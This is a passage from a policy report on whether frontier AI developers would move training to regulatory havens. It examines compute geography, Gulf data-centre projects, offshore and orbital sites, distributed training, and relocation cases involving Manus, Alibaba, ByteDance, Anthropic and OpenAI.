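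Britain had legalised a closely related treatment in 2015, but required a licence for each clinic and approval for each patient. Its first births were reported in 2023, seven years after Zhang's. A medical team or frontier developer that wants to be first may care more about avoiding such a delay than about the cost of compliance. But unlike a doctor, who can claim success after one birth, a developer needs an enormous amount of equipment before it has any results to show.

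### Matching the parts of an AI developer

No single industry is a good model for a whole AI developer, because its parts resemble different cases.

| Part of the developer | Closest case | What the case suggests | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | A ship's flag | It can move quickly if a rule depends on registration | Rules on training and sales apply wherever the company is registered |
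| Ownership of models and profits | Shifted profits | A subsidiary can own them while staff and servers stay put | Export controls may apply to the transfer, and safety rules can follow the servers |
| Data centres | Factories | Modest extra costs rarely outweigh power, customers and existing sites | AI capacity grows much faster than heavy industry, so new sites soon matter more than old ones |
| Training on rented chips | Used batteries | Work can go to plants that already exist abroad | Few places have enough spare chips for frontier training |
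| Researchers | Embryo-editing teams | A ban can make a small group look abroad | Researchers can leave, but need far more equipment than a clinic does |
| A model on sale | A ship in port | Buyers' countries can raise standards in the haven | A model used in private never reaches the inspectors |

The most impressive figures for the haven view come from shipping and tax, and they include the ships Nussbaum used in his argument. But firms can change where they register ships or report profits without moving their operations. Evidence from factories is a better guide to data centres, and it suggests that most safety rules would not drive data centres away.

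Suppose, using invented figures, that a data centre costs $5 billion a year to run, a tenth of it for electricity, and that safety licensing adds $50 million, or 1 per cent. A country with the same licensing rules but electricity 10 per cent cheaper would save the developer as much as a country with no licensing. A developer choosing a site would probably spend more time on the power contract than on the licence.

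Delay could change that calculation. The largest sites are doubling in capacity about every seven months, so a developer that waited that long for a licence could find its rivals training on twice as much equipment. Factories seldom face this problem, because a steelworks that opens half a year late is still useful. Legislators who want to keep developers at home may therefore achieve more by speeding up approvals than by making them cheaper.

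A developer that obeyed a halt on training could not build its next model at any price, so its position would be closer to Preventive's than to a steelmaker's. The biomedical cases suggest that some people would then look abroad, but the small number of countries open to Preventive suggests that a widely adopted ban can leave them with few places to go. These cases involve only a handful of people, so they are weak evidence of whether a company with investors and thousands of employees would do the same.

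The evidence favours the view that developers won't move frontier training to havens to avoid a rule that only adds cost. It gives much less reason to expect them to stay when a rule imposes long delays or an outright ban, and less still to expect small teams to stay when they can rent what they need.

The best test would arise if one country imposed a binding rule on frontier training and another country with enough electricity and chips had no such rule. Researchers could then compare where the affected companies train new models with where they run existing ones for customers. Both activities use data centres and respond to electricity prices and taxes, but only training would fall under the rule.

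Suppose the companies did 80 per cent of each activity at home before the rule, and three years later they do 50 per cent of their training and 75 per cent of their customer work there. The home share has fallen by 30 percentage points for training and 5 for customer work, so the rule would be the likely cause of the extra 25-point fall in training. Researchers would still have to check for other differences between the two activities, since serving customers often requires sites near them and training does not.

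A large gap would support the view that havens will form. Finding no gap would count against that view only if the companies had been free to leave, because a government that blocked their chips from going abroad would also prevent a gap. Researchers would also have to look for companies that stayed at home but kept their models just below the rule's threshold, and for new companies that started abroad to avoid the rule.

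## Which countries could host a frontier project

A frontier developer gains little from weak rules in a country without the electricity and chips to train its next model. Only the United States and China now have both on a large scale, and China is short of chips. Any other country that wants a frontier project has to get its chips from a supply chain that the American government can cut off.

### Where the compute is and who owns it

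In March 2025 the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China around 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). China's share seemed to reach 40 per cent at the start of 2022, but the dataset covered so few systems then that the rise may not have been real.

Epoch AI now keeps a more detailed survey of individual sites. Its researchers search satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations, and estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. They check the results against permits and company statements. By late November 2026 the survey covered 99 data centres with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. Most are in the United States, especially Texas, Ohio and Virginia, and the foreign sites include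 two in Malaysia.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the survey covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Permits are harder to find in many countries, and sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Better coverage could change the national shares considerably, but it probably wouldn't reveal a gigawatt site in a small country, because a site that size is hard to hide from satellites.

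Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, counted the countries where nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers rent out AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the providers' 225 "regions", or clusters of connected data centres, had such chips. These regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

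The count of twenty-four possible hosts is a reasonable guide to where somebody could train a model, but a poor guide to where a frontier developer could. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that the method records which chips a provider offers in a place, not how many. In an updated version of the count, the OECD puts a location in its top tier if it offers just one model of chip capable of training, such as the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. The count also leaves out private clusters, including some of the largest sites in the world.

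Ownership is even more concentrated than location. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Governments can regulate their own companies' conduct abroad, so it matters to a would-be haven who operates its data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, based on public information. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment value, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American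 share was 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies had 5 per cent of the total value, though public information on Chinese projects is sparse.

If a permissive state invites Microsoft to build a data centre, the US government could still order Microsoft to report on a tenant or cut it off. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation. They could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value, and their data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

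New plans are more geographically spread out. North America's share of the power in proposals for sites above 100 megawatts fell from 80 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 per cent, but developers announce many more sites than they build.

### Building a comparable site

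Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts and is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. By Epoch's rule of thumb, each gigawatt of computing capacity costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. On that basis, Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that Epoch expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

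Few countries could power several sites of this size. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 gigawatts would be about 5 per cent of the average load on the American grid and 2.5 per cent of China's.

A smaller state with 1.4 gigawatts of electricity to spare could power one gigawatt of chips, on Epoch AI's usual assumption about cooling and other overheads at sites not run by the biggest cloud companies. Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, is planned to have one gigawatt for its chips. According to Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, land clearing began in June 2025. Epoch expected the first 200 megawatts by December 2026 and the full gigawatt by January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. On the same timetable, another state would need 18 months to open the first part and about two and a half years in total.

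The timetable assumes that the chips arrive. Let *N* be the site's planned capacity in H100s, *q* the number of chips it may import each year, and *k* the number of H100s that each new chip can replace. The time to fill the site, in years, is

*N* / (*q* × *k*).

Epoch expects Stargate UAE to have the equivalent of 2.02 million H100s, and reported export agreements suggest that its owners can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A *k* of 2.5 is about right for the chips that Nvidia sold in 2025, and it should be higher for later generations.

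| H100s replaced by each new chip | Years to fill the site at 100,000 chips a year |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 |

Under a quota like this, the state could easily finish the buildings years before it had enough chips to fill them. Epoch's date of January 2028 therefore depends on much faster chips, a more generous quota or both.

A site can also fall behind the frontier while it is being built. When land clearing began for Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, the largest site in the world had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the plan was for about ten times that. The record has since risen more than sevenfold. If it keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 5.9 million by January 2028, and Stargate UAE will open with a third of that. It could still train very capable models, but a developer that depended on it alone would no longer have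 the most compute.

A state without spare electricity would take longer still. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* notes that new power plants and transmission lines can take considerably longer to develop than the data centres they supply.

### Chip suppliers and their governments

Nearly all the chips in these sites depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, while Google and Amazon design their own. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one foundry in Taiwan, TSMC, makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind leading models. TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A new host needs all of these companies to keep supplying it, directly or indirectly, so the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands each have something close to a veto.

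The United States has the strongest veto because its export controls reach far beyond its borders. Redwood Research points out that this veto would limit even a company that had already invested heavily in data centres abroad.

If chip deliveries to a host were vetoed, it could keep running the chips it already had for years, and could train useful models on them. But it would fall behind quickly at the current rate of growth, and a developer planning its next three models would know that before moving there.

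China is the only plausible alternative supplier, and it cannot yet supply much. Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. AI chips need large amounts of fast "high-bandwidth" memory, which Chinese companies struggle to make. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total advantage of roughly a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

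Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, just 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. China could equip a modest haven, but exporting enough chips for a frontier project would divert them from its own developers, who badly want them.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states come closest to meeting the requirements. They have energy, land and government money. Local opposition and possible grid delays also give American developers reasons to look abroad that have little to do with rules on AI models. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their local area, and an International Energy Agency estimate that the grid could delay around 20 per cent of planned data centre projects.

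The United Arab Emirates is the furthest along in hosting a frontier project. Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which the UAE and US governments announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States and places it under a technology agreement between the two countries. OpenAI worked closely with the US government on its part of the deal, according to the company's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

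To get the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Even then, Washington released the chips slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026). If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, each full allocation would provide about 6 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power.

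The US relaxed its restrictions on the UAE in July 2026 and gave approved organisations better access to chips. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, call the change significant and say it is unclear what the US got in return. Chip supply is therefore a weaker constraint on the UAE than it was a year ago, but the change was one administration's decision, and a later decision could reverse it.

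War has made the UAE a less attractive location. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the later parts of the campus across the country and are considering underground sites and air defences. G42 says that work is progressing as planned. A developer that moved there to avoid inspection would be putting tens of billions of dollars of equipment within range of Iranian missiles.

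Saudi Arabia's plans are larger than its current projects. Humain wants to build more than six gigawatts of capacity, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres. At Epoch's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost about $228 billion. Hancock reports that Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, but the licence it received hours later covered about 6 per cent of them. Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia is for around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with large deployments due from mid-2027. Elon Musk has also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. It would be big enough for serious training, but much smaller than the largest American sites.

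Saudi Arabia has also considered giving foreign data centres a special legal status. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let some data centres on Saudi soil, often called "data embassies", operate under another country's law by agreement with that country. A site under American law would not free an American developer from American rules, and might make those rules easier to enforce. The arrangement would help a developer escape them only if a more permissive third country agreed to have its law apply to the site, and the chips would still need an American licence.

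The American government may also try to stop companies from building in the Gulf at all. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and would put a huge tax on those that did, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) says the threat adds risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. It is unclear how such a tax would apply to Stargate UAE, where G42 leads construction and probably owns the chips while an American company uses them.

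With American approval, the UAE could plausibly host a frontier project within a couple of years, and Saudi Arabia some time later. Developers might use either country to avoid European rules, a US state's safety law or local opposition to construction, but they would struggle to escape the federal government there because they would need its approval for the chips. Malaysia also has large sites, some of which serve Chinese companies, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips (Naharnet, *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, 2026).

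### Data centres at sea and in orbit

A developer that put its chips on a ship or a satellite to avoid host states would still be subject to the law. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from its shore. Up to 200 nautical miles out, it also has exclusive jurisdiction over installations for economic purposes. On the high seas, a ship falls under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, with a few exceptions. A ship without a nationality has no flag state to protect it, and any country's warships may board it.

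This makes a ship the only place where changing a registration could change the rules on training. If a floating data centre operated on the high seas under Liberia's flag, Liberia would be its host state and could be as permissive as it liked. But the developer's home state could still regulate the company and its staff, and the chips would still need export licences. A ship with the capacity of Colossus 2 would also have to generate about 1.7 gigawatts at sea.

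Space companies have less freedom to choose which state regulates them. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. States must also authorise and supervise what their private companies do in space. Under a later convention, only a "launching state" can register an object. This is a state that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A company that launched from Florida could not have its satellites registered by a country that had no part in the launch.

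Subsea and orbital data centres are far from frontier scale. In June 2026 China opened its first subsea data centre off the Shanghai coast, where Chinese law applies. AGSI thinks neither subsea data centres nor the space-based computing proposed by American technology executives is likely to provide enough capacity in the near term. Repairs are much harder on the seabed than on land, and harder still in orbit. For now, a developer looking for weak rules would do better on land.

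### Cheaper training and scattered sites

More countries could be hosts if training needed less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. After about two and a half years, a country with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, about a fifteenth of Colossus 2, could train a model as good as the best one Colossus 2 can train today, in the same time. Many of the 24 countries in the Oxford count might eventually manage this, but they would still be behind the frontier.

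The number of states that could undermine a rule depends on what legislators want it to achieve. That number rises every year if they want to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level of AI capability without supervision, but it may hardly rise at all if they only worry that the leading developer will leave.

Training one model across many sites would let ten countries with 100 megawatts each jointly host a gigawatt project that none could host alone. The main obstacle is communication, because the chips have to keep combining their updates to the model during training, and links between cities are much slower than those inside a building.

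Suppose a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each. Each full exchange between sites then transfers two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If each training step takes ten seconds, exchanging after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. If the sites exchange only after every 500 steps, they train for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, so the chips are idle about 3 per cent of the time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

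Spreading training across several sites would help a developer get around electricity shortages and make the project harder to spot, because each host would see only a mid-sized data centre. But the developer would need just as many chips, whether it put 1.5 million H100s at one site or 150,000 at each of ten, so the suppliers' governments could still veto the project unless the developer could rent chips already in place.

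The best evidence that more countries could now host a frontier project would be a leading model that a developer trained across several countries, and that performed about as well as one trained at a single site with the same number of chips. A less direct sign would be if the largest training runs kept growing while the largest single sites grew more slowly, since developers would then presumably be joining sites together. However, a run split between Texas and Ohio would show that the method works without making any other country a host.

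## What happened when AI firms moved or were invited to move

No frontier developer has left its home state. The closest case is Manus, a start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta. China then undid the sale. Alibaba and ByteDance have moved some of their training abroad but remain Chinese companies. European governments courted Anthropic while it was in trouble with its own government, and OpenAI has talked about leaving some places but stayed in them.

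### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in April 2022, and engineers there built the early version of the product. The group set up a Singapore company in about 2023, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis on the website of the legal directory Chambers, so Manus already had a foreign company to move into when it launched its agent in March 2025.

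The pressure on Manus to leave China came mainly from the United States. In April 2025 Manus raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investment firm. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into the deal. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon 2026) adds that becoming Singaporean could have helped Manus get advanced Nvidia chips. On this account, Manus moved more to change its nationality than to find weaker AI rules, so Singapore was not quite a regulatory haven.

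By mid-2025, a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore had replaced the structure centred on Beijing, according to Zhang (2026), who studies China's technology industry at the University of Technology Sydney. The Cayman company is the least certain part of this account, because Chambers found it only in press reports and could not verify its name.

Accounts of how many people moved also differ. Zhang writes that Manus transferred 40 of its 120 employees, all core engineers, and laid off the rest, while Chambers cites reports that most of the staff in China moved. In December 2025 the company said it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. If only 40 came from China, more than half of that workforce was new or already abroad. Either way, the headquarters and the most important engineers moved, so the relocation was more than a legal change.

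Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier developer would be, because it built its agent on other companies' models and had no large training cluster to leave behind.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but Fortune (2025) cited a report that it was more than $2 billion, and another press estimate was $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China, which suggests that Manus still had operations there.

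China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal against its rules on exports, data and investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were by then based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

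It is unclear whether this was a formal travel ban, though the distinction may have made little difference to the two founders in Beijing. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it had no information about a ban, and the *Wall Street Journal* described the restriction as guidance.

On 27 April the NDRC announced that it had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, and the companies had no right of appeal. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, calls this the first time China had unwound a completed deal under its 2021 rules on foreign investment and security.

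### China's claim on a Singapore company

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chambers reconstructs how Chinese law could still apply:

1. Manus began as a project in China, at a Beijing company in which Xiao still held 28 per cent in early 2025.
2. The order refers to the Manus "project" and not to shares in the Singapore company. This suggests that officials treated the work in Beijing, the move and the sale as parts of one continuous business.
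3. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly", so buying the Singapore company could count as an indirect purchase of the Chinese project.
4. The security rules apply when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in a field such as key technologies.
5. If the parties have already completed a prohibited investment, they must restore the situation that existed before it.

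The argument is weakest at the second step. A company that did its early research in China might hire new engineers abroad and rewrite its software, and at some point it would presumably stop being the same project. Neither the order nor the published rules include a test for when that happens. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, expects Chinese regulators to look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, whatever its corporate structure. Zhou thinks officials probably also saw the move as an attempt to evade Chinese rules, which is a reasonable guess, but the NDRC has not confirmed it.

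Other Chinese laws would have been harder to use. The export catalogue then in force covered some AI technology, such as speech recognition, but only if it was designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Chambers could not show that Manus's technology was on it. Officials also cannot use export rules to reverse a change of ownership, as O'Melveny points out. In October 2026, China proposed a much broader list of AI technologies, which would make the catalogue's narrow coverage less of a problem.

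China's ties to the people and companies involved probably mattered more than the wording of its investment law, because they gave it a way to enforce its legal claim. Meta said that the deal complied fully with the law, and it could have refused to obey an agency with no authority in California or Singapore. But the two founders had gone back to China when officials called them. Some of Manus's early investors, including Tencent, do most of their business there, and Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies. A founder with no family, investors or customers in China would have been much harder for China to pressure.

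Singapore did not try to protect Manus. In July 2026 Chee Hong Tat, a government minister, said that China's intervention had not broken Singaporean law and that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave for Singapore (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). A haven would have to take the opposite position, and Singapore trades too much with both China and the United States to want to do that over one start-up.

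### Undoing the sale

By early June Meta had barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the original investors were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In July Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026).

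Separating the data took longer. In August, Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that the company would delete what certain users had generated since the day of the sale, though they could copy it first. Meta's engineers had also learned from Manus in the five months before June, and that knowledge is much harder to return than investors' shares.

On 1 September Manus said it had resumed independent operations under its founding team. In October it raised more than $500 million from the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and existing backers including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Its annualised revenue had reportedly grown from $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million in June, so the dispute did not ruin the business.

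China got its way over who could own Manus, so the change of nationality that the company's move to Singapore was supposed to bring about has not lasted. But China has not so far made the company move back. *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* (Mandal, 2026) still describes it as based in Singapore. Any joint venture in China would probably be a step towards a stock-market listing in Hong Kong, which Manus will not begin before 2027.

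Other companies have had similar trouble. The clothing retailer Shein moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2022, but Mandal reports that it still needed Chinese approval for its planned Hong Kong listing and received that approval in July 2026. That month, China also introduced rules on outbound investment that let regulators demand the reversal of completed deals abroad under specified conditions.

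Gordon suggests that Chinese founders may respond by starting their companies abroad instead of moving them there later. China would lose those developers, and it would have a weaker claim on a company whose engineers had never worked in China.

### Chinese models trained in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology firms, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. The companies wanted Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China, so they leased computing power from data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. The practice had grown since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls on China.

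The arrangement worked because the chips never went to China. An operator in Malaysia or Singapore could buy them legally and rent them out, since American chip rules did not yet cover rentals. In June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* had described a smaller example, in which four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers their employer had rented there, then take it home. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the company had perhaps 2,400 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier project uses.

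Alibaba and ByteDance moved very little of their operations. Their owners, headquarters and most of their researchers stayed in China, as did some of their model training. Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so a company that wanted to adapt a model using its Chinese customers' records had to do so in China. DeepSeek, which had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls tightened, reportedly trained its models in China.

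This is the best evidence that training can move quickly when the incentive is strong enough. It is weaker evidence about havens, because Alibaba and ByteDance were getting around a foreign government's controls rather than escaping their home state's rules. China had no obvious reason to stop them, since the finished models strengthened Chinese companies and no foreigner gained control of anything. Beijing treated Manus more harshly because its owners were selling the whole business to an American rival.

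The companies got what they wanted for at least a year, until the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. Because the chips were American technology, the US government could still change the terms of access, even though the companies had gone abroad to avoid its rules. A Chinese developer renting servers with Huawei chips would not have this problem, but it would have little reason to go abroad for them.

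An American developer that rented chips in Malaysia to avoid a halt at home would be in a worse position than Alibaba, because it would be defying its own government.

### Anthropic and its European suitors

Anthropic had a much stronger reason than most companies to consider leaving the United States. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected those limits and in early 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

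Britain tried to take advantage of the dispute. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that British officials were preparing proposals for Anthropic, ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing there. Later that month the company announced a new London office with room for about 800 people, roughly four times its staff in the city.

Anthropic expanded in London rather than relocating there. Relocation would mean that it was doing work in London that it used to do, or would otherwise have done, in the United States. Nothing suggests that the company closed American offices or moved its main training to Britain. It already had a London office and had signed a cooperation agreement with the British government in February 2025, a year before its dispute with the Pentagon became public. It was also growing very quickly and hiring in several countries. The dispute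 may have made London more attractive, but the company would probably have rented more space there anyway.

The June export controls on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 put more pressure on the company. Austria then wrote to the European Commission, hoping to bring the company to Europe. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The order cut off foreigners' access to the models, but according to ABC News, Anthropic took the models offline, which would have cut off Americans as well. Accounts that say foreigners lost access therefore understate the effect on customers. Anthropic had a practical reason to take the models offline. A company can block website visitors from France, but it usually can't tell whether a customer in Seattle is a French citizen, which matters under the rule on deemed exports. The order also covered Anthropic's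 own staff, so a French researcher in San Francisco could have lost access to a model he or she had helped to build.

For this reason, moving to London or Vienna would have done little to help Anthropic in June. A larger London office would have meant more foreign employees who needed permission to use the company's own models. A headquarters in Austria would not have lifted US restrictions on model weights still on American servers. A European government could offer buildings, visas and perhaps money, but not a licence from the US Commerce Department.

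Austria's choice of recipient also suggests that a small state could not support a frontier project alone. A country of nine million people could host a headquarters, but the project would need computing power from across the EU and a political promise to resist American pressure, which only a much larger bloc could plausibly offer. Even then, Anthropic would have left an unpredictable government for one with much stricter AI rules on paper. That might be worthwhile for a company that wanted legal protection, but it is the opposite of what the haven view predicts.

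The US government imposed the controls and then removed them, so neither side clearly won. The European offers probably had little effect on the outcome, because Anthropic could not have moved in 18 days. The episode does not show whether Washington would let a frontier developer leave, since Anthropic never asked to. It does suggest that even severe pressure from a home government will not quickly drive out a company whose chips, customers and staff are mostly in that country.

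### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, accused him of blackmail. Two days after the London remarks, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

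The EU passed the Act in 2024, with duties for providers of general-purpose models. OpenAI kept its service running, opened offices in several European cities and said in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. The withdrawal Altman had talked about would have meant giving up a market, without moving OpenAI's headquarters, researchers or main data centres, which were in the United States.

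The threat may still have influenced the law. Lawmakers were negotiating the rules for general-purpose models at the time, and OpenAI had already lobbied for lighter treatment. But France and Germany also wanted to protect their own developers, and hundreds of companies were lobbying, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the threat.

A dispute in California came closer to a relocation. OpenAI wanted to turn its business, which a non-profit controlled, into a more conventional company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was examining the plan because the state supervises charities' assets. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked it. The company said it had no plans to leave.

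In October Bonta agreed not to oppose a revised plan, and the concessions he announced included a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. OpenAI got its restructuring, and Bonta got safety commitments and kept a large employer in the state. If the reported discussions were a threat, they helped make staying, which OpenAI said it intended to do anyway, something it could offer in return for approval.

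Moving to another state would not have fully freed OpenAI from legal oversight either. The company was already registered in Delaware, and California still had authority because the charity operated and held its assets there. A new headquarters in Texas would not obviously have ended an inquiry into assets built up in San Francisco, and every federal law would still have applied.

In December 2022, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, and several national AI associations published the most cited survey on the AI Act, which covered 113 European start-ups. About 16 per cent, or roughly 18 companies, said they were considering either stopping AI development or moving outside the EU. The figure combines the two options, so it doesn't show how many were considering moving.

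The start-ups were also reacting to a draft of the law. A third of them expected their products to fall into its high-risk category, while the Commission had estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would. Some of those considering a move may therefore have been worried about rules that would never apply to them. The organisers also had a stake in the law, and companies unhappy with it were probably more likely to answer the survey.

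A better survey would go back to the same companies a few years after the AI Act took effect and find out where they train their models, employ their engineers and pay tax. It would also need a comparison group, because European start-ups often move to the United States for investors and customers, and a company that left in 2025 may have left for reasons unrelated to the Act.

Even sincere respondents can be wrong about what they will do, and a company that hopes to change a bill has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to move. Suppose that 5 per cent of companies would really move if a certain rule passed, and that 90 per cent of those companies threaten to leave beforehand, as do 60 per cent of the companies that would stay. Only about 7 per cent of the companies making the threat would then go, so legislators would learn very little from hearing it. A signed lease abroad or an application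 for an export licence would be much more informative, since a company that intends to stay would rarely pay for either.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Restraint | What moved | What stayed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025–26 | American limits on Chinese firms, then China's review of the sale | Headquarters, legal control and core engineers | Ties to Chinese investors; the project's origin in China | China undid the sale; Manus kept its Singapore base |
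| Alibaba and ByteDance, reported in 2025 | American chip controls | Some training, on rented servers | Ownership, headquarters and most researchers | Worked for at least a year, until the US restricted remote access |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pentagon designation and export controls | Nothing; its London office grew | Headquarters, main training and ownership | The US lifted the export controls; no relocation |
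| OpenAI and the EU, 2023 | Draft AI Act | Nothing | Its European service | The Act passed and OpenAI stayed |
| OpenAI and California, 2025 | Review of its restructuring | Nothing | Headquarters | A revised plan went ahead and OpenAI promised to stay |

Moving freed these companies from some rules. Training in Malaysia gave Alibaba and ByteDance access to chips they could not buy at home, and Manus could raise money and hire staff in Singapore. But China could still exert control over the companies after they moved. It was stricter about foreign ownership than about computing abroad, much as its draft export rules would be. A developer that tries to leave China by selling itself to an American company will now probably fail.

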